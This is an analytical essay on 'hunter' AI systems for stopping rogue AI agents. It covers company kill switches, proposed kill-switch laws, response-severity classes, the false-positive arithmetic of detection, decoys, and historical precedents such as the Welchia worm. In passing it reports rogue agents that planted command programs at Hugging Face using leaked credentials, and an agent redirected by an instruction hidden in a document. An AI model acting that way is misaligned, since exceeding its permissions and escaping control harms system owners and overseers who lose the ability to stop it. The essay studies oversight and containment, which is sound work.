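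OpenAI has such a rule for its more capable models. When an alert suggests a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. Pausing when unsure is sensible on OpenAI's own machines, where OpenAI suffers most of the harm from a mistaken pause. It would be harder to justify on a stranger's payroll server, where a mistake by the hunter would harm the stranger.

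Microsoft argues that once a company has thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, its security staff cannot check every alert, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). A global hunter would have this problem on a far larger scale. Reviewers who had to approve thousands of stops an hour might do so without reading them, which would make their approval useless as a safeguard.

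Most companies have so far either kept people involved or done very little. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11 per cent said they automatically blocked an agent that went beyond its assigned task. Another 38 per cent waited for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent just logged it. These figures concern agents on the companies' own systems, where automatic blocking raises the fewest legal problems.

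### What companies can already stop

OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all announced ways to restrain agents in October and November 2026. The three products act at different points, and all depend on control that the company or its customer already has.

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November, cuts an agent off from its model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A research job registers with a central service and receives an identification number. The job sends this number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on OpenAI's chips. The engine checks with Control Room before it answers. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the engine refuses all further requests from that job.

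The widely quoted 35 seconds is the longest this should take after the order arrives. OpenAI says the lag comes from a store of recent permissions, which it needs to handle the volume of requests, and that it is trying to reduce the lag to zero. The figure does not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which was the slow part in September.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because researchers constantly rewrite the code of their own jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the inference layer has fewer and more uniform routes, so a faulty experiment cannot easily bypass the check. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without Control Room. If the service fails, the engines refuse every request until it works again. That is a cautious choice for a research laboratory, which mainly loses work during an outage, but a hospital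 that used the same design for an AI system on its wards would lose the system whenever the safety service broke down.

Control Room stops the model's output but leaves the job's own code running. In July's attack, it could have prevented the agents from composing new commands, but the programs they had already planted at Hugging Face would have kept checking for commands until Hugging Face removed them. Control Room also can't reach a model whose weights have left OpenAI's computers. It covers only research infrastructure, and OpenAI says it has other ways to take down the models it serves to customers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room has stopped, or how many of those stops were caused by false alerts.

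CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch works inside a customer's company. An authorised administrator triggers it, and the product records each action in an audit trail. CrowdStrike says the software stops a running agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a checkpoint for the customer's AI traffic, and an endpoint is a device on the network, such as a laptop or server. According to SiliconANGLE, the gateway was still in pre-beta in September, with general release planned for the next quarter. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists termination on the endpoint as the next step.

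The distinction matters for an agent that doesn't use the gateway. If an employee runs a small open model on a laptop, its requests may never leave the machine, so a stop at the gateway wouldn't affect them. The product's other two functions, blocking a restart and cutting network access, would limit the harm, but a program already running on the laptop could continue there until the endpoint function is available. Ariel Parnes, of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did.

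Microsoft's controls, announced on 19 October, are more graduated. They can let an agent keep reading data but not write it, limit the files and services it can reach, or make it wait for a person's approval. When the risk is higher, they can isolate or stop the agent. Mynavi News gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims and encounters a malicious instruction hidden in a document. If the agent then tries to do something unrelated to expenses, the system treats the attempt as a risk and can restrict the agent.

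Microsoft gives each agent its own identity, separate from that of the employee who uses it, so revoking the agent's login doesn't lock out the employee, as it would if they shared one. The agent's permissions can also shrink or expire when its task ends, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). Other AI agents, which Microsoft calls Guardian Agents, investigate suspicious changes and either recommend containment or apply it. People set the policies and keep control over important decisions.

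Of the three, Guardian Agents most resemble a hunter because they are AI systems that search for misbehaving agents and may act against them, but they work only within one customer's systems. Microsoft says it can find 60 types of agent on local machines, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that its sensors can also detect unknown ones. It cannot detect agents on machines without those sensors. These products can block connections, withdraw permissions and stop agents only because somebody with authority over the systems has already given them access.

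### The kill-switch bills

Two bills in the US Congress would require some of these stopping mechanisms. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the summary in SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*, developers of the most advanced AI would have to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems and agents. They would also have to tell the Department of Homeland Security when they lost control of a system, or when sabotage or serious collateral damage occurred. The department could seek penalties of up to $20 million a day from developers that did not comply. In September, senators announced a separate bill with an "emergency button" to make shutting down AI systems easier.

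California may follow. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety, and the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

As SC Media describes it, the House bill concerns what developers can do to their own systems. That would help against a rogue agent that depends on a commercial model, because anyone who spotted the agent, including a hunter, could ask the developer to cut it off. It would help much less against an agent that uses an openly available model, because the developer usually can't shut down copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Requiring developers to maintain a shutdown switch also wouldn't give anyone permission to enter a stranger's machine.

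Even on a company's own systems, it may be unclear who should trigger a shutdown. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should do it when AI is part of a business product. A developer that shut down a popular model because of one rogue agent would also stop the customer-service desks, coding tools and hospital software that relied on it. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. He recommends that companies control their own agents and keep outside agents out, which requires none of the powers in the lower part of the table.

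### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework tries to match the severity of the response to the severity of the incident. It covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify. He divides responses into three classes:

- Class 0 covers measures that disrupt no more than a single facility, such as closer monitoring or isolating particular systems.
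- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down groups of data centres or splitting up networks.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power, and accepts catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

The damage an incident threatens should be about as large as the damage the response would do. For accidents, such as trading agents that drive each other into a spiral, Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. If an AI deliberately resists control, he wants people to authorise each step, with more severe measures needing approval from a higher level of government.

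Gruetzemacher's table puts "countermeasure AI deployment" in Class 0, the lowest, beside enhanced monitoring, but a footnote puts Vermeer's tool AI, which includes the hunter/killer, in Class 1. He doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps he has in mind a defensive AI that works inside one data centre with the operator's permission. That would fit his definition of Class 0 and be similar to what Microsoft sells.

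A global hunter doesn't fit well in Class 0. The classes measure how much infrastructure a response disrupts, and a hunter that worked perfectly would disrupt very little because it would remove only the rogue agent from each machine. But it would need permission, or the ability, to enter machines almost anywhere. Network operators don't need that access to split up their own networks, which is a Class 1 measure. Gruetzemacher himself expects that an effective hunter would have to be about as unconstrained as the rogue AI. He also says that no single country could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. A global hunter therefore belongs near the top of any scale used to decide whose approval a response needs. If officials treated it as Class 0, someone fairly junior might be able to release it.

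Class 1 is a closer fit, but it still ranks the hunter by the disruption its operators intend. The hunter's access also determines how much damage it could do by mistake. A program with administrator rights in a thousand power stations could cause a Class 2 blackout even if its only task was to delete a few files.

Disconnecting networks to contain a rogue AI would also obstruct a hunter that travels over them. Gruetzemacher would first cut off the computing power, networks or electricity the rogue depends on, and only then send in a hunter to remove what was left, because, he reasons, a shutdown can cut those supplies faster than a hunter can. This order makes sense for slowing the rogue down, but if the authorities had disconnected the networks, the hunter could not reach the remaining copies until someone reconnected each part or carried the software to the machines by hand.

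## How often would a hunter accuse innocent systems?

Every power a hunter could use does harm if the hunter targets an innocent machine. Even if the hunter had a tiny error rate, most of the machines it targeted might be innocent, because innocent machines would normally far outnumber rogue ones.

### A worked example

The base rate is the share of examined systems that are rogue. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent systems that the hunter marks as rogue. Precision is the share of marked systems that are rogue, and it is the figure that matters to the owner of a marked machine. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the false-positive rate, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent does not mean that 99.9 per cent of the hunter's accusations are right.

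In an invented example, a hunter examines 100 million workloads (programs running on servers or rented machines), of which 1,000 are rogue agents. It catches 99 per cent of the rogue agents and wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of everything else. It therefore marks 990 rogue workloads and 99,999 innocent ones. Its precision is 990/100,989, or about 1 per cent, which means about 99 of every 100 accusations are false.

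If b is the base rate, d the share of rogue agents caught and f the false-positive rate, precision is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). The table uses the example's figures and changes only f.

| False-positive rate | Innocent workloads marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
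| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 | 91% |

Catching more rogue agents hardly changes this. A hunter that caught all 1,000 would still have a precision of about 1 per cent.

The hunter's precision depends heavily on the base rate of rogue workloads, and nobody knows what that would be. The same hunter's precision would be about 50 per cent with 100,000 rogue workloads instead of 1,000, and about 0.01 per cent with ten. Its accusations would therefore be most often correct during the kind of mass outbreak that Vermeer and Amodei fear, and least often correct during routine searches on ordinary days. This is a good reason to be more wary of a hunter that runs permanently than of one that somebody releases in an emergency.

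A permanent hunter would also scan the same machines repeatedly. If each daily scan had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a given innocent workload, the hunter would flag about 31 per cent of innocent workloads at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower because false alarms would tend to recur on the same unusual machines, whose owners would then face repeated accusations.

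### Axelsson's calculation

Neglecting the base rate when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that looks for intruders on computer networks. He argued that false alarms limit the software's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

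The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users. Its computers log about 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, the figure drops to 58 per cent. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the office gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2 per cent of alarms are genuine, even with perfect detection.

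Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour raised false alarms at least ten times too often. Some detectors that looked for known patterns of attack came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. These detectors are long out of date, but a hunter would face the same trade-off. A rogue agent can write new code for each machine it enters, so a hunter would have to look for unusual behaviour as well as known patterns.

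Axelsson chose the figures for his example office himself, and he said that proving detectors would never be good enough would take as much work as proving they would be. His argument shows how low the false-positive rate has to be, but not whether modern AI could achieve it. Erbacher (2022) revisited the problem more than two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and still found relatively high numbers of false positives.

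### Why a second check helps less than it should

One remedy is to check every marked system again. If the second check has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it would confirm 980 of the 990 rogue workloads in the example and only about 100 of the 99,999 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Real checks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the hunter marks a hospital's backup program because it sends a huge encrypted file to a new address at three in the morning. A second check that examines the same transfer will probably find it suspicious for the same reason. If the second check repeats the mistake for just 1 per cent of the wrongly marked workloads, about 1,100 innocent workloads remain marked and precision is only 47 per cent.

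Two AI reviewers built on the same model might well share far more than 1 per cent of their errors. A second copy of METR's AI reviewers, for example, would presumably have been as credulous as the first. A check is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the hospital to ask whether it has changed its backup provider. But a call is slower and depends on someone at the hospital being available to answer.

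### Why lawful agents look like rogue ones

Lawful AI agents are likely to cause many of these shared errors, because their work can involve the same steps a rogue agent might take to escape. An agent asked to move a company's online shop to a cheaper cloud provider might open an account, pay with a company card, log in with an employee's credentials, copy several hundred gigabytes overnight and start helper agents to test the new site.

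Whether an agent is rogue depends on permission, which may leave no trace on the machine. Two agents could use the same model and tools and produce almost identical traffic, even if only one was doing work that somebody had asked for. To tell them apart, a hunter would need to see their instructions or ask their operators. Even the instructions may not be enough, because they can be ordinary, as in Vardi's example of the data-collecting agent.

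Legitimate security work is especially hard to tell apart from an attack, because companies hire testers, and increasingly use AI agents, to break into their own systems. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed a real warning sign because they thought it was part of a hacking test. A hunter could make the opposite mistake and shut down an authorised test or another company's defensive agent.

Ordinary software can also prompt false accusations. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, note that regular contact with an outside server may mean that an attacker is sending commands, or that an update service, a monitoring tool or an antivirus program is working normally. As businesses use more agents of their own, more innocent systems will resemble rogue ones. The base rate would then fall unless rogue agents multiplied just as fast.

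### What tests of AI defenders have measured

PocketAgents is a set of AI agents that investigate security alerts and can request that an attacker be cut off. The agents cannot block anything directly. They must submit a structured report with the target, the evidence and the requested action, and ordinary software rejects the report if it is badly formed or the action is not on an approved list. This limits what an agent can do by mistake, but a well-formed report can still name the wrong machine.

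Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small simulated company network under an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for the attacker's command server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. They planned 36 runs with six models, but the AI providers rejected the requests for three of the models, leaving 18 usable trials. In 13, the system blocked the correct target between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In four, the software rejected the model's output because it lacked the final report, and in one the model classified the attack as unconfirmed. In all five failures, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

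In the most impressive trial, a single outside address carried both legitimate monitoring traffic and the attacker's commands. The agent picked out the malicious connection and left the monitoring alone. A hunter would need that precision. But the researchers ran no trials on a network without an attack under way, and they say their results cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

Estimating the false-alarm rate would take a much larger experiment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent innocent cases without a single false alarm. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/f. The cases would also have to resemble the machines the hunter would meet, and nobody has a representative sample of the world's computers.

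Wider research on defensive agents is not very reassuring either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents in security, covering both attack and defence. It identifies alert fatigue from false positives as the main recurring failure of defensive agents: staff see so many false alarms that they stop taking alarms seriously. The vast majority of the defensive systems keep a person involved and may usually act alone only on low-risk tasks such as sorting alerts, whereas a global hunter would act alone on some of the riskiest tasks.

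Shahriar and colleagues do describe some good results, such as a system by Schwartz and colleagues that drafts detection rules from threat reports with 92 per cent precision. But threat reports are about attacks, so what the system looks for is common in them, and the figure would not carry over to a search of 100 million mostly innocent workloads. A benchmark by Chona and colleagues is closer to a hunter's task, because agents must find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. The leading models they tested failed badly. Progress has been fast and newer models may do better, but a better detection rate alone would not solve the problem of false alarms.

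### False alarms at banks

Banks have run automated searches for rare wrongdoing for decades, and their figures are some of the best available for a comparable task. Monitoring software raises an alert, staff review it, and the bank files a suspicious activity report if it cannot explain the transaction. The 19 US banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of the reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

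Smaller banks can have a worse ratio. Napier AI, a compliance company, cites a US government audit in which a large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation, and nine, or about 0.1 per cent, led to a report.

The figures don't mean that 99.9 per cent of that bank's alerts were false, or that 96 per cent of the larger banks' reports were useless. A report records only a suspicion. GAO (2020), the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if, for example, it knows of no reasonable explanation for it. Investigators may also use a report without ever contacting the bank. According to ABA Banking Journal, more than 87 per cent of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. Still, the figures show that people must sort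 through many alerts to find any worth acting on. A hunter's alert might lead straight to a shutdown, without the review that a bank's alert gets.

The sorting takes a lot of labor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a Bank Policy Institute survey which found that completing a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, about ten times the government's estimate. The institute represents large banks that want lighter duties, so its figure may be too high. If a hunter's operators spent that long on each of the 100,989 marked workloads in the example, the review would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 people.

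Pooling data could reduce the errors. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested joint analysis of payments that institutions normally examine separately. It reported up to 80 per cent fewer false positives than with the existing approach. This supports giving a hunter wider access to records, although that would reduce privacy. But even an 80 per cent reduction would leave about 20,000 innocent workloads marked in the example, and precision would still be below 5 per cent.

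Investigating the systems a hunter flags can also reduce false accusations. BIS's *Project Hertha* describes a joint experiment by the BIS and the Bank of England that looked for financial crime in simulated records of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. When the system flagged an account, the account's provider investigated and sent back the result so that the system could learn. Payment Expert (2025) reported that false positives increased without regular feedback. A hunter that deleted whatever it flagged would often destroy the evidence it needed to discover its mistakes.

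### Decoys

Decoys can provide stronger evidence than a search for odd behaviour. A decoy might be a fake password in a file, an empty server, or a database of invented customers. Lawful users have no reason to touch it, so an innocent system rarely triggers the alarm. US agencies recommend that AI companies use canaries, which rely on the same idea.

Suppose, again using invented rates, that 30 per cent of the 1,000 rogue workloads in the example touch a decoy, but only 1 in 10 million innocent workloads does. The decoys would flag 300 rogue workloads and about ten innocent ones, a precision of 97 per cent. They would miss 700 rogue workloads, far more than the original hunter would, but an accusation based on a decoy would be much more credible. A decoy alarm is also a good second check, because a backup program that looks suspicious for sending a large file has no particular reason to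 try a fake password.

If Hugging Face had planted a decoy credential in the public dataset where OpenAI's agents found real ones in the July attack, an agent that tried it might have revealed itself. But a security researcher checking for leaked passwords to warn their owners might have tried it too. Search engines, vulnerability scanners and backup software also open things nobody meant them to open, and a lawful agent with a vague instruction to "look through everything" might do the same. Operators would have to identify these innocent users and systems and exclude them, and a rogue agent could then try to imitate them.

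A decoy shows where activity came from, but not who caused it. In the July attack, a decoy that recorded the address of the agents' relay would have pointed to Modal's customer. An attacker could arrange this deliberately. The PocketAgents trials ran on a testbed designed for studying deception, but they measured only whether the agents blocked the attack, so they provide no false-positive rate for decoys.

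### When is a probable mistake worth making?

A hunter with low precision may still be justified in acting. People evacuate buildings when a fire alarm sounds, although most alarms are false, because evacuating does little harm and a fire can kill them.

Let p be the probability that a marked system is rogue, C the harm from shutting down an innocent system and L the harm from missing a rogue one. The expected harm is (1 − p)C if the hunter shuts the system down and pL if it leaves the system alone. Shutting it down therefore does less expected harm when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which is the same as p being greater than C/(C + L).

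If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A marked workload in the example has about a 1 per cent probability of being rogue, so under the rule the hunter would shut down all 100,989 of them. The 99,999 wrongful shutdowns would do 99,999C of harm, whereas leaving the 990 rogue workloads running would do 990,000C. Leaving them all running would be better only if a miss did less than about 101 times as much harm as a wrongful shutdown.

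This is a serious argument for accepting a hunter that is usually wrong, and its arithmetic is correct, but it treats C and L as fixed amounts. Shutting down one clinic's appointment system is a nuisance when the clinic next door can take its patients. Shutting down 100,000 systems at once may stop both clinics, their shared laboratory and the company that would normally repair them. Real failures of trusted security software suggest that the harm could then be far more than 100,000 times that of a single shutdown.

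L may also be smaller than it looks. The hunter in the example misses ten rogue workloads. If those ten can copy themselves and replace the 990 it stopped, the shutdowns only delay the disaster, and each is worth less than L. If L is extremely large, the rule produces absurd results. An unmarked workload in the example has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being rogue. Anyone who believes a miss would do more than 10 million times as much harm as a wrongful shutdown would have to conclude that the hunter should shut down everything it examines. L is mostly guesswork, so whoever estimates it has a great deal of influence over how many innocent systems the hunter stops.

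It also matters who bears the harm of a mistake. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told a US congressional subcommittee that banks over-report suspicious activity because they face penalties for accidental omissions. He said they also classify everyday customers as "high risk" and often drop them. Court speaks for the Bank Policy Institute and wants lighter regulation, but the incentive he describes is plausible. A bank that misses a money launderer pays the penalty, while a customer who loses an account bears much of the harm of a false alarm. The operator of a global hunter would be in a similar position. If it bore only a tenth of C and all the blame for a miss, its shutdown threshold would be roughly a tenth of the one the rule recommends.

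The best reply to the threshold argument is that the hunter can also check a marked workload again before acting. Suppose an independent check costs 0.01C per marked workload and has the same error rates as the original search. Checking all the marked workloads costs about 1,000C, the remaining wrongful shutdowns cost 100C, and the ten additional rogue workloads that the check misses cost about 10,000C. The total is about 11,000C, compared with 100,000C for shutting down every marked workload immediately. Even if the second check wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, the total rises only to about 12,000C.

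The delay could cancel this saving if rogue agents copied themselves in the meantime. In the example, the check remains worthwhile unless the delay adds more than about 90C of damage per rogue workload, or 9 per cent of L. An automated check that takes seconds would usually be fast enough, whereas one that takes a week might not be. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related case for ordinary networks, arguing that acting on every signal is costly because of false alarms but that ignoring signals makes a detector useless. It proposes policies based on a waiting time instead.

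### Mistaking a state's attack for a rogue AI

A hunter can also be right that a system is hostile but wrong about who controls it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, examined this problem. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants, who included current and former US officials, had to recommend a response before anyone knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

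Their preferred responses to the two cases were incompatible. Participants regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Mistaking a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one could therefore mean threatening the country whose help they needed most urgently. The opposite mistake could mean asking the attacker for help and sharing details of the defence with it.

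The government can't simply choose between acting and waiting, as it would under the threshold rule, because an action that limits the damage under one explanation increases it under another. Participants looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively, which is when blaming the wrong party would be most dangerous.

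The exercise did not measure how often officials would get the attribution wrong. Each run had between 10 and 16 participants, and RAND had decided in advance who the attacker was. But a hunter could make the same mistake. From outside, an agent like the one the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE could look exactly like a rogue agent, even though an army controlled it. A hunter that removed it would have interfered with a military operation, and the army that sent it might not believe it was an accident.

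## What happens when a trusted defender attacks the wrong target?

In autoimmune disease, a person's immune system attacks tissue that it normally protects. Similarly, an autoimmune failure in computing occurs when a defender, such as security software, mistakes something it should protect for a threat and harms it. Nobody is known to have run a global hunter, so the best evidence about such failures comes from older defensive systems. Some of the worst damage came from a bug or side effect in software that many machines relied on, rather than from mistaken identity.

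### How the body restrains its own defences

T cells are white blood cells that detect infections, and some kill infected cells. Each T cell carries receptors, surface proteins that bind to particular molecular shapes. The body builds these receptors by combining genes at random, which could in theory produce more than 10^15 kinds (Fernholm, 2025, *They understood how the immune system is kept in check*). This lets the body recognise microbes it has never encountered, but it inevitably also produces some T cells that bind to the body's own tissue.

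Many of these cells die before they can do harm. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where other cells display proteins from many parts of the body. A T cell that binds strongly to one of these proteins normally destroys itself. *Immune tolerance* (Karlsson Hedestam and Kämpe, 2025) reports that some dangerous cells survive anyway, so the body needs further restraints. One is that a T cell generally needs a second signal from another immune cell before it attacks. If it binds to a target without that signal, it becomes unresponsive. A decoy alarm could similarly give a hunter separate evidence of danger before it acts.

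Regulatory T cells provide another restraint. They hold back other T cells, partly through direct contact and partly by using up a substance those cells need to multiply. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for identifying regulatory T cells and the gene that controls them.

In 1995, Sakaguchi and colleagues took immune cells from healthy mice, removed the regulatory T cells and injected the rest into mice without a thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. Mice that received the missing regulatory cells soon afterwards stayed healthy. Brunkow and Ramsdell later traced a fatal disease in another strain of mice to a fault in a single gene, now called Foxp3. Boys with a faulty human version can die of autoimmune disease unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Losing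 one kind of restraining cell can therefore be fatal even though the body has other safeguards.

Regulatory T cells also help the body tolerate foreign but harmless things. For example, they help prevent a pregnant woman's immune system from rejecting the foetus and contribute to tolerance of ordinary gut bacteria. A hunter would need a comparable way to leave lawful software alone, even if that software was unlike any it had seen.

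### Random detectors

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) adapted the thymus's test, which immunologists call negative selection, to detect changes to computer data. The software first cuts the protected data into short strings. It then generates random strings, called detectors, and discards any that match the protected data. The remaining detectors can match only something new, so a match means the data have changed.

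In a small example, the protected data include the strings 1000, 1001 and 0011. The method generates four candidate detectors, discards 1000 and 1001 because they match protected strings, and keeps 0111 and 0101. If 0011 later changes to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it and raises the alarm. With longer strings, Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in enough neighbouring positions, so one detector can cover many possible changes.

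Suppose each of N detectors independently matches a random pattern with probability p. The probability that all of them miss an intruder is then (1 − p)^N. With 3,000 detectors and p = 0.001, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent.

Forrest and colleagues tested the formula in experiments with 46 detectors, each with about a 5 per cent chance of matching a random string. The formula predicts that such a set would miss 9.4 per cent of changes. The detectors missed 8.5 per cent when protecting eight strings and 15.7 per cent when protecting 128. The method did better on a file infected by a real virus, where ten detectors caught the change in every trial.

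The same formula can also apply to lawful behaviour, though the paper does not discuss this. The detectors' only information about what is lawful comes from the sample used to select them. If a lawful program does something absent from that sample, and its behaviour looks as random to the detectors as an intruder's, at least one detector will match it about 95 per cent of the time, so a hunter that attacked on every match would usually attack it.

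Changing the number of detectors doesn't solve this. With 6,000 detectors, the hunter would miss about 0.25 per cent of intruders but attack 99.75 per cent of new lawful behaviour. With 700, it would miss about half the intruders and attack about half the new lawful behaviour. The two percentages always add up to 100 because the method treats both groups identically.

The 95 per cent figure is too pessimistic for many ordinary changes. An updated payroll program mostly repeats what the old version did, and the method has already discarded the detectors that match those parts. The figure is more realistic for something like a company's first AI agent, which might open accounts and copy files in ways nobody there has done before. Even if the sample omitted the lawful behaviour of only 0.1 per cent of 100 million workloads, a global hunter would attack about 95,000 innocent ones.

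Forrest and colleagues said in 1994 that the protected data should be "fairly stable", but normal activity on a working computer is often less stable than that. In *Computer Immunology* (1997), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji recorded the short sequences of requests that a printing program made to its operating system. The number of distinct sequences grew from 171 after one month to 354 after four, mostly because of network errors under heavy load. A detector trained on the first month would have flagged many of the later sequences as abnormal.

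The unfamiliar behaviour also appeared when the network was already struggling. During an outbreak of rogue agents, companies would switch to backup systems, copy data in a hurry and log in at odd hours. A hunter trained on ordinary activity could therefore make its worst mistakes in the emergency it was built for. This would partly offset the gain in precision from the higher base rate of rogue agents during an outbreak.

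In their 1997 article, Forrest and colleagues preferred to let one layer of defence miss some intruders rather than raise false alarms, because another layer could catch them. A hunter's operators might instead accept false alarms if they believed that one surviving copy of an agent could restart an outbreak.

The researchers also recommended giving every site its own detectors, so that an intruder missed at one site would probably be caught at another. This would also reduce the risk of a mistake becoming a disaster. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 10 per cent chance of having its new pharmacy software mistaken for an intruder and attacked. If all the hospitals use identical detectors, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 10 per cent chance that all 100 lose the software on the same day. If they use independent detectors, the average number of failures is still ten,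 but about 90 hospitals keep the software and can help the others.

### Welchia, the worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Blaster spread between computers through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It tried to remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch, and it was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004, according to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*. Welchia is probably the closest real precedent for Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, since it broke into strangers' computers to remove a hostile program.

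Welchia did damage mainly through its search for more machines. It sent out huge numbers of ICMP messages, which computers use to check whether another machine is reachable. If 5,000 infected computers each sent 200 messages a second, and each message was only 100 bytes long, they would produce 800 megabits of traffic a second, more than many organisations' main connections could carry in 2003.

Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) quoted a Navy captain calling it an "unintentional denial-of-service attack" and reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs' network could not handle the load. Rowe (2003) wrote in *Re: Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*, a message to a university security list, that the worm "effectively stopped all traffic"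 at Oakland University, where the effects of a power cut made matters worse.

The Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out. Welchia, which was meant to remove Blaster, got in anyway because it entered machines that lacked Microsoft's patch, whether or not they had Blaster. The Navy's computers therefore suffered Welchia's side effects even though they had no Blaster infection to remove.

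The Navy took days to recover. Welchia struck at 3:05 in the afternoon, and the Navy said it had contained the worm the next afternoon, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The later article puts containment on Wednesday morning, about a day and a half after the attack began, with the cleanup still under way. Elsewhere, Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, the job the worm was supposed to do, a Symantec manager said in ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003).

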